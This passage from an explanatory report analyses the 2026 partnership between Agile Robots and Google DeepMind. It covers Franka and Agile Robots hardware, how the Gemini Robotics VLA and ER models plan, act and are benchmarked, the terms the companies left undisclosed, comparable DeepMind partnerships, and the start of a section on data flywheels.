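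*The Franka Emika Robot* (2024), a survey by the arm's developers, also credits the arm's affordability, its accurate mathematical models and the software that other laboratories shared. The developers have an interest in praising the arm, but independent users give similar reasons. *TC-IDM* (2026), a paper on generating robot movements from video, says it uses a Franka arm because the torque sensors in every joint allow compliant control when contact is unpredictable.

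Once many laboratories had the same arm, others had a reason to buy it too, because they could then compare results and train on each other's demonstrations without adapting them to a different robot. Franka has extended this idea to two-handed work with the FR3 Duo, which Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported in September 2025. It puts two FR3 arms on one mount, with 14 torque sensors in total. An optional kit adds two grippers, two wrist cameras and a head camera. Customers can record demonstrations and test the trained model on the same set-up. Franka Robotics' *FR3 Duo* still labels it a prototype.

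The FR3 is less convincing as a factory robot. It carries 3 kilograms, has no protection against water and, according to the July 2026 data sheet, was still going through safety certification. Diana 7, a stronger arm, could make up for some of these limits. RoboticsTomorrow's *Now compatible with FCI* (2025) reports that Diana 7 has worked since early 2025 with the Franka Control Interface, the software connection that researchers already use. A laboratory can therefore move its control software to the stronger arm fairly easily, though the trained model may still need fine-tuning for the new body.

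### AgileCore and the place of a Gemini model

AgileCore is Agile Robots' software for setting up and running automated work. It connects robots, cameras, grippers, transport vehicles and factory controllers from different manufacturers, so engineers don't have to program each one in its own language. According to Agile Robots' *AgileCore*, the software includes a visual editor for building workflows, a library of ready-made skills, a program that runs them and dashboards for monitoring. A software kit lets customers add their own skills.

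For the connector job, an engineer might build a workflow that waits for the door to arrive, photographs the socket, picks up the plug, inserts it, checks the result and signals the conveyor. AgileCore would run these steps in order and record any faults. AgileAI, an assistant that uses language and vision-language models, can set up tasks from instructions such as "Pick and place the blue part".

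Gemini models could take over two parts of this arrangement. Gemini Robotics-ER, DeepMind's embodied reasoning model, could turn an instruction into steps and check whether the plug is seated, a role that overlaps with AgileAI's. The Gemini Robotics VLA could replace a single skill, such as finding the socket and guiding the plug towards it. The rest of the workflow could stay scripted.

Agile Robots also has its own models that do some of this work. When it launched Agile ONE, the company described a system with separate layers for planning, rapid response and fine motor control (Agile Robots, 2025). A Gemini model would probably compete with the company's software in the first two layers, but probably not in the third, at least if that layer includes impedance control.

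A large model is unlikely to replace the impedance controller because such models are too slow. ROS's *Class Robot*, the documentation for Franka's robot software, says a program must return its next command within the 1,000-hertz control cycle, or the robot won't accept it. That leaves less than a millisecond. A model in a remote data centre would normally need longer than that just to receive the sensor readings and send back an answer. A model on the robot avoids the network delay but still has to finish all its calculations in that time.

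The model also can't replace the emergency stop, the certified speed limits or the connections to other machines. Agile Robots continues to develop the lower layers itself. A job advertisement in all about automation's *Agile Robots SE* is for an engineer to design impedance, force and whole-body controllers. Agile Robots probably has the most to contribute to the partnership through these controllers, since a robot running DeepMind's models can only be as gentle as the controller that carries out their commands.

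### A humanoid or two arms on a base

Agile Robots presented its first humanoid robot, Agile ONE, in November 2025. It is 174 centimetres tall, weighs 69 kilograms, carries up to 20 kilograms and walks at 2 metres per second, according to heise online's *Munich robotics company Agile Robots showcases its first humanoid robot*. It has cameras, laser distance sensors and two five-fingered hands with 21 joints each. The company intends it for fetching and carrying, loading machines, using tools and fine manipulation.

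The argument for a humanoid is that a factory's shelves, handles, tools and gaps between machines already fit people, so a robot of similar size and shape could use them without expensive changes to the building. It could also move to another station when demand changes. *Agile ONE humanoid robot for industrial applications* (Bergmeier, 2026) presents the robot as a supplement to existing automation for tasks that have been hard to standardise. Chen similarly argues that the value for customers lies in a whole production system rather than a humanoid on its own.

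For work at one station, though, legs are mostly a disadvantage. The Thor 20 arm weighs 72 kilograms and lifts 20, both close to the figures for Agile ONE. It reaches 1.7 metres, repeats positions to within 0.1 millimetres and runs on mains power. Agile Robots' launch statement and product page contain no repeatability figure for Agile ONE. A walking robot also has to keep its balance while it pushes, and any sway of the body moves the hand. Videos show Agile ONE picking up screws, but heise online considered it an open question whether the robot could do more delicate assembly.

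Short battery life would probably not keep a humanoid from working a full shift. Agile Robots had not disclosed a figure for Agile ONE at launch, but Boston Dynamics (2026) gives four hours for its Atlas humanoid, or two with heavy lifting. Atlas can change its own battery in three minutes, so an eight-hour shift of heavy lifting would require three changes, or nine minutes in total. A battery charges in an hour and a half, so two would be enough. The robot's cost and how often it makes mistakes will probably matter more, and neither is known for Agile ONE.

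Two arms on a fixed base can do most of what the connector job requires. One can hold the cable out of the way while the other inserts the plug. If the work is spread over several stations, the arms can go on wheels. Franka's Mobile FR3 Duo has two FR3 arms on a driving platform, although each arm still lifts only 3 kilograms. Factory floors are usually flat, and transport vehicles such as the iw.hub already drive on them.

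Wheels are usually a simpler way than legs to move a robot between stations. A humanoid makes more sense where there are steps or spaces too narrow for a wheeled base. In a car plant, that could include some of the work inside the cabin. There, the robot would have to fit cables and trim in an awkward position, which is much harder than the carrying and machine loading that Agile Robots also offers it for.

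## How the Gemini Robotics models of 2025 work

When Agile Robots and DeepMind announced their partnership in March 2026, the Gemini Robotics family consisted mainly of a vision-language-action model (VLA), also named Gemini Robotics, and an embodied reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER. DeepMind introduced both in March 2025 and described them in *Gemini Robotics* (Abeyruwan, Ainslie and colleagues, 2025). It introduced a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself in June, then Gemini Robotics 1.5 and ER 1.5 in September. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2025) describes the September models.

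Later versions have surpassed these models' results. Google DeepMind (2026) announced ER 2 and On-Device 2 in July 2026, and version 2.5 has since appeared. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the current family still divides the work between a VLA and an ER model.

### From camera image to movement

DeepMind built the first Gemini Robotics vision-language-action (VLA) model from Gemini 2.0, a general model trained on text, images, audio and video, and trained it further on robot demonstrations. Over 12 months, people teleoperated a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots and recorded thousands of hours of work on thousands of tasks. ALOHA 2 is a low-cost research robot with two arms and two-fingered grippers, set up around an 80 by 40 centimetre table. DeepMind mixed the recordings with web documents, computer code, images, video and questions about physical scenes.

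The mixture is meant to let a robot act on words and objects that no demonstration contains, and it worked to some extent. When DeepMind gave instructions in a language absent from the robot recordings, the VLA still completed some tasks, while the comparison models failed almost completely.

Large models of this kind are slow and need special hardware, so DeepMind split the VLA in two. The larger part, the backbone, runs in a data centre. It is a distilled version of the ER model, meaning a smaller, faster network trained to imitate it. The other part, the decoder, runs on the robot's own computer.

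In the connector job, one cycle would go roughly like this:

1. The robot's cameras photograph the door, the plug and the gripper.
2. The robot sends the images to the data centre with an instruction such as "push the grey plug into the upper socket".
3. The backbone processes the images and the instruction together and returns an intermediate result.
4. The decoder turns this result into an action chunk, a short sequence of movements for the robot to carry out while the model computes the next one.
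5. The robot's ordinary controller carries out the movements one by one and sets the motor torques.

Each movement is a set of numbers, for example a target for each joint and for the gripper opening. On an arm with impedance control, such as the FR3 or Diana 7, these numbers would set the position of the far end of the virtual spring.

The VLA's inputs could be a weakness for this job. DeepMind's summary of version 1.5 lists text and images but no force readings, whereas the network in the Stuttgart connector experiment received the forces at the gripper. A plug pressing against the rim of a socket looks much like one a fraction of a millimetre away, so a model that relies on cameras may react to the contact late or not at all.

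### Bridging a delay of a quarter of a second

DeepMind cut the backbone's response time from seconds to less than 160 milliseconds. The whole path from camera image to action chunk takes about 250 milliseconds. If the VLA produced one movement per cycle, the arm would receive four commands a second and would probably move in jerks. Because each chunk contains several movements, the arm receives 50 commands a second.

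The number of movements that the robot needs to get through one delay is the delay multiplied by the control rate:

0.25 s × 50 per second = 12.5

A chunk must therefore hold at least 13 movements, and 13 is enough only if the robot requests the next chunk as soon as it starts the current one.

The real number is probably higher, because the images behind a chunk are already 250 milliseconds old when the chunk arrives. If the chunk's movements start from the moment the cameras took the pictures, those for the first 250 milliseconds are out of date on arrival. The rest have to last another 250 milliseconds until the next chunk, so a chunk needs 0.5 × 50 = 25 movements. An extra 100 milliseconds of network delay would add five movements to the lower estimate and ten to the higher one. DeepMind's report does not give the actual chunk length.

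Long chunks keep the motion smooth, but the robot carries them out without reacting to anything that has happened since the last picture. If the plug hits the rim just after the cameras take a picture, the next picture might come 250 milliseconds later, and the movements computed from it another 250 milliseconds after that. At 50 millimetres per second, the target would by then have moved 25 millimetres too far. A soft arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre would be pressing with 12.5 newtons, which a sturdy connector would probably survive.

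This is close to a worst case. A well-trained model would approach the socket more slowly. DeepMind also writes that the decoder compensates for the backbone's delay, though without explaining how. If the decoder can adjust a movement by itself, the arm may react sooner.

### The On-Device version

On 24 June 2025, DeepMind gave selected testers a model that runs entirely on the robot (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*). The model doesn't need to exchange data with a data centre, so it works without a network connection. This is useful in a factory, where a lost connection could otherwise stop the line.

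The smaller On-Device model was somewhat less capable than the one in the data centre. DeepMind fine-tuned both on seven tasks, including zipping up a lunch box and drawing a playing card, using fewer than 100 demonstrations per task. The On-Device model's success rate averaged about 68%, compared with 80% for the larger model and about 53% for the best earlier model that ran on a robot. In tests with changed surroundings, instructions and object positions, it succeeded in roughly 52 to 74% of attempts. The larger model succeeded in 60 to 75%, so the gap was sometimes small.

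On-Device was also the first DeepMind VLA that outside developers could fine-tune. They had to join DeepMind's trusted tester programme, which gives organisations early access to models that are not public. DeepMind trained the model only on ALOHA robots, but then adapted it to a pair of Franka FR3 arms and to Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. Parada reports that the Franka arms folded a dress and fitted industrial belts, but gives no success rates for them.

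### What the ER model outputs

The ER model produces text rather than movements, but the text can contain coordinates that other software uses to steer a robot. Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* describes the first version as recognising objects, working out their size and position, and predicting the path and grip needed to move them.

| Output | What the numbers mean | Possible use in the connector job |
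|---|---|---|
| Point | Height and width in the image, each from 0 to 1,000 | The middle of the socket |
| Flat box | Two opposite corners, on the same scale | The part of the image that contains the plug |
| Grasp from above | A point and an angle from −90 to 90 degrees | Where and at what angle to close the gripper |
| Box in three dimensions | Position, size and three rotation angles | How far away the door is and how it is tilted |

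A user can describe the target in ordinary words, such as "the empty space to the left of the pan", and the model returns a point. Conventional vision software usually has to be set up for a fixed list of objects, so the model could save a lot of work in a plant with 1,000 connector variants.

The coordinates are fairly coarse, though. If a table 80 centimetres wide spans the image, one step on the scale of 1,000 is 0.8 millimetres. Industrial connectors can leave as little as 0.2 millimetres of play, so even the best possible point would be too imprecise for the final insertion unless the camera were much closer. The three-dimensional boxes use two decimal places, so each step is a centimetre if the unit is metres. DeepMind acknowledges that points and boxes may not be precise enough for fine control.

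The ER model also sometimes points to the wrong place. In a February 2025 test of pointing to parts of objects, 71.3% of its points landed on the correct part, compared with 46.1% for ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash and 16.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a test of pointing to free space, it scored 45%, well behind the 63.8% of Molmo, a model that specialises in pointing.

### Planning, tool calls and checking

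DeepMind first tested whether the ER model could run a robot without a VLA. It gave the model a short list of functions for finding objects, moving the grippers, and opening and closing them. The model wrote a plan and then program code for one step at a time. After each step it received a new image and the state of the grippers. In one run, a gripper closed to pick up a banana, but the measured distance between its fingers was zero, so it was holding nothing. The model's next output stated that the grasp had failed, and it tried again from a different position.

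This method succeeded in 53% of attempts across seven simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each, compared with 27% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a real ALOHA robot, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts across three tasks and never folded a dress. When DeepMind added ten demonstrations to the model's instructions, without further training, the average rose to 65% and the robot folded the dress in five of nine attempts. These results were good for a model that had not trained on robot movements, but they show why DeepMind built a VLA for finer work.

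Starting with version 1.5, the ER model could use a VLA as a tool. In a tool call, the model outputs the name of a function and its inputs, and other software runs the function and returns the result. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) lists Google Search, a VLA and user-written functions as possible tools. DeepMind opened ER 1.5 to all developers but kept the VLA for selected partners.

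The model also performs success detection. Given the task in words and one or more camera views, it determines whether the robot has finished. Several views help because an arm often hides the object it is handling. Speed also matters, because a correct answer is of little use if the scene has changed by the time it arrives. DeepMind therefore ran the model five times a second on recorded robot work and penalized it for computing time.

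On a set of 15 public tests of embodied reasoning, ER 1.5 scored 59.6, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 51.7 and GPT-5 at 51.1. That lead comes entirely from pointing and similar spatial tasks, which make up half the score. GPT-5 was better at answering questions about images and video, scoring 71.4 against 66.5. ER 1.5 was also worse than its predecessor, with 70.9 against 87.9, at pointing to the usable part of an object, such as a handle, a skill that matters for robots that have to grasp things.

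### One instruction through both models

Suppose a worker tells the robot to connect the grey cable to the next door. DeepMind's reports contain no test of this job, but in the system they describe it could go as follows:

1. The ER model receives the instruction and the camera images. It calls a function that looks up the door's variant and learns that the cable belongs in the upper socket.
2. It writes a plan with three steps: pick up the grey plug, pass the cable behind the bracket, and push the plug into the upper socket.
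3. It sends the first step to the VLA as an ordinary sentence.
4. The VLA moves the arm. If picking up the plug takes four seconds, the robot carries out 200 movements from about 16 chunks.
5. The ER model checks the images in the meantime. Once the plug is in the gripper, it ends the step and sends the next one.
6. After the insertion, it calls a function that runs an electrical test. If the test fails, it tells the VLA to pull the plug back and try again.

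The electrical test is there because a camera may not show whether a plug is fully seated or a millimetre short. An engineer would have to supply the test function and the connection to the factory's order system.

Because the two models exchange ordinary sentences, engineers can read the ER model's instructions and replace either model without rebuilding the other. But sentences don't convey exact positions well. "Slightly to the left" could mean one millimetre or ten, so the ER model can do little to help the VLA hit a socket, even after choosing the right one.

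DeepMind tested the VLA with and without ER 1.5 on eight longer tasks, four on ALOHA and four on a pair of Franka arms. One task, packing the ingredients for a mushroom risotto, required a web search. Another, putting blocks in a drawer, had nine steps. The VLA on its own got at most 44% of the way through a task on average, while the VLA with ER 1.5 often reached nearly 80%.

DeepMind also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, in place of ER 1.5:

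| Cause of failure | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better planning. The same VLA moved the arms in both cases, so clearer instructions or chance may explain the drop in its own failures from 13% to 9%.

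Planning is probably less of a problem in a factory than in these tests. The steps for connecting a cable are known in advance and rarely change, so an engineer could script them in AgileCore. The remaining errors would mostly be the VLA's failures and mistakes in judging when a step is finished. These had a combined rate of 13% in the tests, which is far too high for a production line. The ER model would be more useful where orders vary a lot or where the robot has to recover from something unexpected.

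### Written reasoning before a movement

The VLA in version 1.5 can also write short pieces of reasoning before it moves, which DeepMind calls thinking. If told to sort clothes by colour, it might first write that the gripper should move left, closer to the clothes, and then make that movement. This splits a difficult problem into two easier ones. The underlying Gemini model is already good at language tasks such as breaking a long instruction into short steps, and "move left" is much simpler to turn into motor commands than "sort the clothes".

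In DeepMind's tests, the same VLA made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks with reasoning switched on than with it off. Reasoning also helped the robot recover from some mistakes. While Apollo was packing a bag, a water bottle slipped out of its right hand and landed near the left. The model then generated an instruction to pick the bottle up with the left hand, and the robot did so.

A factory technician could also read the text to find out why a robot had stopped or picked up the wrong part. DeepMind supports this with examples rather than measurements, and the text would be a reliable explanation only if the robot's movements reliably follow it. Writing the text takes time, which matters little when the robot is choosing which cable to pick up but could matter a lot when a plug is already touching the socket.

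### Motion transfer between robots

DeepMind trained the first VLA on data from ALOHA robots, and it needed fine-tuning to control any other type of robot. For version 1.5, DeepMind trained a single model on recordings from ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid, and this model could control all three with the same weights.

DeepMind changed the model's architecture and training method so that the model would learn what the movements of different robots have in common, because pooling the recordings does not by itself ensure that a skill carries over from one body to another. DeepMind calls this method motion transfer. It has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the method, so outsiders have to judge it by the results.

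To test it, DeepMind gave each robot tasks that appeared only in another robot's recordings:

- ALOHA received ten tasks from the Franka recordings, such as hanging a roll of tape on a wall hook. ALOHA's own recordings were mostly of work on a flat table.
- The Franka arms received 11 tasks from the ALOHA and Apollo recordings, such as opening a drawer by its knob.
- Apollo received seven tasks from the ALOHA recordings, including pushing a wardrobe door open.

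Models trained on only one robot's recordings did badly. The benefit of adding other robots' recordings depended on how much data a robot already had. ALOHA had the most, and these recordings helped it little until DeepMind also used motion transfer. The Franka arms had a moderate amount and benefited from both the added recordings and motion transfer. Apollo had the least and gained the most from the added recordings, but motion transfer helped it less. DeepMind suggests that motion transfer may work less well when the robots' bodies are very different.

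Agile Robots' Diana 7 is built much like the FR3, so skills learned on Franka arms would probably carry over to it fairly well. The company's Agile ONE, which has legs and five-fingered hands, is more like Apollo and would probably need more data of its own.

However, the model had already been trained on data from all three robots in the experiment, and only the tasks were new to each robot. The results therefore don't show that the 2025 model could control a Diana 7 without any demonstrations from one.

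### How many demonstrations a new task needed

The most detailed figures on training effort come from the first VLA, in *Gemini Robotics*:

| Test | Robot | Extra demonstrations per task | Attempts per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short tasks from the training data | ALOHA 2 | None | Several | Above 80% on half the tasks |
| Eight new short tasks | ALOHA 2 | Up to 100 | 10 | Above 70% on seven tasks |
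| Six long, difficult tasks | ALOHA 2 | 2,000 to 5,000 | 12 or 20 | 79% on average |
| Four industrial tasks | Two Franka arms | Not stated | 20 | 63% on average |

DeepMind compared the VLA with two other models. One was π0, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence that DeepMind rebuilt and trained on its own recordings. The other was a diffusion policy, a smaller network that starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. DeepMind ran the models one after another on the same robot in random order, so that changes in lighting or motor wear would not favour one of them.

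For the short tasks, 100 demonstrations took between 15 minutes and an hour to record. The VLA succeeded in all ten attempts on two of the eight tasks, but this is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of 80% would do the same on a given task about one time in nine. The other models did about as well on easy tasks, such as pouring lettuce into a bowl. The VLA's advantage was largest on harder ones, such as the first fold of an origami fox.

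The long tasks required far more data. After fine-tuning on thousands of demonstrations, the robot packed a lunch box in all 20 attempts. The job took more than two minutes and included pushing a slice of bread into a plastic bag and zipping it closed. DeepMind also trained the same network on these demonstrations alone, without the earlier training on thousands of hours of other recordings, most of which had nothing to do with lunch boxes, and it failed at every task. For simpler tasks, a diffusion policy trained from scratch on one task was competitive, so a factory with a single simple job may not need a large model.

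### Industrial tasks on Franka arms

Of the tasks in the March report, the four industrial ones are the closest to Agile Robots' business. The robot had to hang tape on a workshop wall, insert a British mains plug into a socket, and fit two kinds of drive belt around pulleys. One of the belts required a force of about 40 newtons. The robot's average success rate was 63% over 80 attempts, or about 50 successes.

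The plug test was stricter than the Stuttgart experiment in that an attempt counted only if a light came on, but it was easier in that a mains plug is large and the second arm held the socket steady. Under familiar conditions, a diffusion policy trained separately for each task did about as well as the VLA or slightly worse. When DeepMind changed the lighting, the starting positions or the objects, the VLA did much better than the diffusion policy. This supports using such a model where conditions vary, but where they don't, it seems to offer little advantage over a small network.

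The arms came from Agile Robots' subsidiary Franka Robotics, but DeepMind ran the tests before the partnership existed. Neither report includes a test on Diana 7, a Thor arm, the Agile Hand or Agile ONE.

For version 1.5, DeepMind expanded its tests to 230 tasks on the three robots. The tasks for the Franka arms included plugging a network cable and a power cable into a computer. DeepMind mainly reported progress scores, which give credit for partly completed tasks. A robot that picked up the network cable, tried to insert it and failed received 0.6 out of 1. An average of 0.6 could mean that no cable ever went in, and a factory would count each of those attempts as a failure. DeepMind also published success rates, which are a better guide for industrial use.

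Version 1.5 handled new objects, instructions and tasks better than the earlier models. DeepMind notes that part of its improvement over the On-Device model came from more training data. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that dexterity stayed at the level of the previous generation, so the version available when the partnership began was probably not much better at inserting a connector than the one from a year earlier.

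## What the two companies announced in March 2026

Agile Robots had access to one of DeepMind's models a year before the two companies announced their partnership. When DeepMind introduced the Gemini Robotics family on 12 March 2025, it named Agile Robots as a trusted tester of Gemini Robotics-ER, the family's embodied reasoning model. The agreement of 24 March 2026 also covers training models and deploying robots, but the companies have disclosed few of its terms.

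### A year as a trusted tester

Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, names four testers of the ER model: Agile Robots, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics (which makes two-legged warehouse robots) and Enchanted Tools (a French maker of service robots). Apptronik had a closer relationship with DeepMind, which was already its partner and had adapted the VLA to its Apollo humanoid. Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025) also lists the testers separately from Apptronik.

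The ER model suits this kind of loose arrangement because robot makers can connect it to their existing controllers. Agile Robots could have tried it on a Diana 7 without sending DeepMind a robot or recording any demonstrations. Parada gives no examples of what the testers did, but DeepMind based some of its internal tests of ER 1.5 on their real-world uses (Google DeepMind, 2025).

DeepMind opened ER 1.5 to all developers in September 2025, so the partnership six months later would have added little for Agile Robots unless it included the VLA. The announcement refers only to "Gemini Robotics foundation models", without naming a version or either type of model. But joint training makes most sense for the VLA, because that is the model that has to learn how a particular robot moves.

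### What the companies plan to do

The companies' basic commitment is to combine DeepMind's models with Agile Robots' hardware. DeepMind had already run its vision-language-action (VLA) model on Franka arms, so the new work would be running it on Agile Robots' other machines and in working factories. Before running on a Diana 7, the model would probably need some demonstrations recorded on that robot.

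Agile Robots' press release doesn't specify which machines will run the models. It describes the company's contribution as "hardware and other AI robotic solutions developed in Germany". The mention of Germany could matter commercially, because a large part of the company's operations is in China. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that the US moved in 2026 to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. But a company can develop a robot in Germany and build it in China, so the wording doesn't show whether a ban would affect Agile Robots' products.

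The two teams also plan to train, deploy and test robots together and use data from real operations to improve the models. They have not explained how they will divide this work. Agile Robots might record demonstrations and send them to DeepMind, or it might fine-tune a copy of the model on its own computers. The first robots might work in a customer's plant or in one of Agile Robots' own.

The companies plan to start with industrial uses, particularly "high-value" ones where "reliability and scale are critical". This is ambitious, since the VLA completed only 63% of attempts at industrial tasks in DeepMind's 2025 tests. Sorting parts into trays would be easier, because the robot could retry a failed grasp, but a customer would probably pay less for it. The choice therefore makes commercial sense, even if it makes early success less likely. The release also mentions "a broad range of applications"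 but lists none outside industry.

### What Chen and Parada said

Zhaopeng Chen, Agile Robots' chief executive, presented the partnership mainly as a business opportunity. He said integrating the models "positions us at the cutting edge of this rapidly growing market", referring to autonomous production systems. By this account, the models could help Agile Robots sell more robots and complete production lines.

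Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at DeepMind, spoke of developing more advanced models and of wanting "to scale their impact across sectors". Parada didn't mention data, although data from working robots is central to the plan described elsewhere in the release. The statement also closely resembles Parada's comment on the Boston Dynamics partnership two months earlier, which was about developing new models and using robots on a larger scale. It is therefore hard to tell from the statement what DeepMind wants from Agile Robots in particular.

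Chen told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that the work consists of "a series of development and deployment phases" in which the teams repeatedly test and improve the system. This implies that robots will go into real use during the partnership rather than after the research is complete. Chen didn't give the number of phases, their dates or what a robot must achieve before the next phase begins. He expected to share updates "over time", and said the use of operational data would follow agreed rules on data governance and security.

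Some press reports claimed more than the two companies had announced. The headline of Wessling and Demaitre's article describes Agile Robots as deploying the models "on its humanoid", but neither the release nor Chen's remarks in the article mention the humanoid, Agile ONE. The companies had not committed to using the models on it, though the idea is plausible because Agile Robots designed it for industrial work and DeepMind already had two partners that build humanoids.

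cioNetworks' *Google DeepMind and Agile Robots Collaborate to Bring AI Intelligence to Robotics* (2026) lists manufacturing, logistics and electronics as sectors for the new robots. The release mentions only industrial and manufacturing tasks. Chen has named logistics and electronics among the industries that use Agile Robots' existing products, so the longer list is a reasonable guess about where the models might go.

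### Terms the companies have not disclosed

The announcement contains no financial terms. Agile Robots might pay for the models, DeepMind might pay for robots and data, or each company might cover its own costs. Calling the arrangement a research partnership makes the last option seem likely but doesn't rule out payments. A licence fee would matter to Agile Robots, which probably still loses money and would have to recover the fee from its customers.

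The companies haven't disclosed how long the agreement lasts either. Without an end date or phase dates, outsiders can't tell whether a year without published results means the work is late.

The companies also have not named any customers or sites, or said how many robots are involved. Chen's statement cites over 20,000 installed solutions as evidence of his company's experience, but he did not say that those machines would run Gemini models.

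The companies also gave no performance target. If a station inserts 1,000 plugs per shift, someone has to deal with ten failures at a 99% success rate, but only one at 99.9%. A factory might accept 99.9% and reject 99%. "Reliable automation" could describe either, so the companies could declare the partnership a success at a rate that few customers would find useful.

The companies' actions since the announcement partly show whether the partnership is exclusive. DeepMind is clearly free to work with other robot makers, including Agile Robots' direct competitors. Agile Robots seems to have some freedom too, because Nvidia, which develops its own robot models, invested in the company in November 2026. But the investment doesn't prove that Agile Robots may use a rival model for the same jobs, since the agreement could still reserve certain tasks or machines for Gemini.

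The most important gap may be who owns the resulting models. Suppose Agile Robots' demonstrations help DeepMind train a model that inserts connectors reliably. If DeepMind owns that model and can offer it to everyone, Boston Dynamics could use it in the same car plants where Agile Robots hopes to sell arms. If Agile Robots owns the version fine-tuned on its own data, it has a model that competitors can't easily get. The companies could also have agreed on a compromise, such as giving Agile Robots exclusive use of the improved model for a period.

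### How DeepMind's other arrangements compare

Apptronik (2024) announced a "strategic partnership agreement" with DeepMind on 19 December 2024 to develop humanoids that can help people in changing environments. Robotics & Automation News reported at the time that Apptronik was already working with Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO. These relationships could give DeepMind access to a car plant or a warehouse, but they belonged to Apptronik. Apptronik had no lasting exclusive claim to DeepMind's models for humanoids, because DeepMind agreed to work on a competing humanoid about a year later.

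That competing robot is Atlas. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced its partnership on 5 January and was more specific about the work than Agile Robots. The joint research was to begin within months at both companies. The partners want Atlas to perform many kinds of industrial task, starting in the car industry. Hyundai Motor Group, a carmaker with its own factories, is the majority shareholder of Boston Dynamics and so has a direct interest in the result.

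Alberto Rodriguez, who directs work on Atlas's behaviour, said Boston Dynamics needed a partner to help establish "new kinds" of VLA for such complex robots. The company therefore seems to expect DeepMind to develop new models, not just provide access to an existing one. Like Agile Robots' announcement, Boston Dynamics' does not give the deal's value or duration, the number of robots, any performance targets or who will own the models.

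Intrinsic is a different case because it belongs to the same corporate group as DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded it in 2021 as a separate business, then moved it into Google shortly before the Agile Robots announcement. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that Alphabet disclosed no price for the move and that Intrinsic sells robot software rather than robots. Intrinsic describes itself as a distinct group within Google that will use Gemini models and work closely with DeepMind. Because both are part of Google, ownership of the resulting models is presumably a much smaller problem.

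| Organisation | Announcement | What it brings | Intended use | Link to workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apptronik | 19 December 2024 | Apollo humanoid | General-purpose work | Existing work with Mercedes-Benz and GXO |
| Boston Dynamics | 5 January 2026 | Atlas humanoid | Industrial tasks, car industry first | Majority owned by Hyundai |
| Intrinsic | By 2 March 2026 | Industrial robot software | Manufacturing and logistics | Existing business customers |
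| Agile Robots | 24 March 2026 | Robot hardware, machines not specified | Industrial and manufacturing tasks first | Existing customers, none named in the release |

Intrinsic, which is part of Google, could compete with Agile Robots. Both sell software to manufacturers, and Agile Robots' AgileCore is meant to run robots from many makers. A factory that wants Gemini models might be able to get them through Intrinsic without buying anything from Agile Robots. The two could also complement each other, with Intrinsic's software running on Agile Robots' arms, but the companies didn't mention Intrinsic in the March announcement.

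### One model for many robots, or many sources of data

DeepMind may have formed these partnerships because it wants a single family of models to control many kinds of robot. There is good evidence for that aim. DeepMind designed the first Gemini Robotics VLA to adapt to different robots, and version 1.5 controlled three kinds. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) calls the next version "the intelligence layer" for adaptable robots. Apptronik and Boston Dynamics supply humanoids for this work, and Agile Robots adds industrial arms.

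But DeepMind doesn't need a partnership with every manufacturer to achieve this. It used Franka arms before it partnered with Agile Robots, and in July 2026 it showed its On-Device 2 model working on Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen robots. Adapting that model to a new two-armed robot usually took fewer than 200 examples. DeepMind could often just buy an arm that is bolted to a table, but a humanoid is harder because it has to keep its balance while the model moves its arms, and the manufacturer's engineers probably know best how to do that.

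The other explanation is that DeepMind wants data from many workplaces. This fits Agile Robots well, because the release includes data collection and describes a flywheel in which data from working robots improves the models. It also explains why a company with industrial customers would be more useful than a supplier of robot arms. The evidence from the other partnerships is weaker. The Boston Dynamics announcement doesn't mention collecting data, and DeepMind reports taking ideas for tests from its trusted testers, not robot recordings. Hyundai's plants or Apptronik's customers could become sources of data, but only if they allow it.

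The two aims are compatible, since a model for many robots is likely to improve with recordings from many robots. Google also has a simpler commercial motive. The Next Web points out that Google makes the software but not the robots, so it needs other companies to bring its models into factories. This accounts for Intrinsic better than the first explanation does, because Intrinsic has industrial customers but no robot of its own. It would also give DeepMind a reason to work with Agile Robots even if the data proved of little use.

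DeepMind has not disclosed whether recordings from Agile Robots' customers go into the shared model or only into versions for Agile Robots, which outsiders would need to know to judge how much DeepMind wants the data. In July 2026 Parada thanked the teams at Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots without describing what any of them had contributed. The demonstrations Parada describes include a two-armed platform from Franka, an Agile Robots subsidiary, packing objects tightly, though it was not necessarily used because of the partnership.

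## How robot data is collected and turned into better models

Agile Robots and DeepMind expect data from deployed robots to improve the models, and the improved models to lead to more deployments. In the March announcement, Agile Robots calls this loop an "AI flywheel" (more commonly, a data flywheel), describes it in one sentence and gives no figures. Whether the loop can work depends largely on what the robots record.

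Developers of robot models can't download most of the training data they need, so someone has to produce it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early language model, on about 300 billion tokens (words and parts of words) from the internet, but Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that there is no comparable public stock of robot recordings. Christa (2026), in *Wo hierzulande Roboter Roboter bauen*, visited Agile Robots' headquarters and one of its factories and concluded that the bottleneck is above all training data, not only the AI models.

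### One turn of the loop

Suppose a robot controlled by a VLA can plug cables into car doors, but fails in one attempt out of five after the carmaker introduces a plug with a longer housing.

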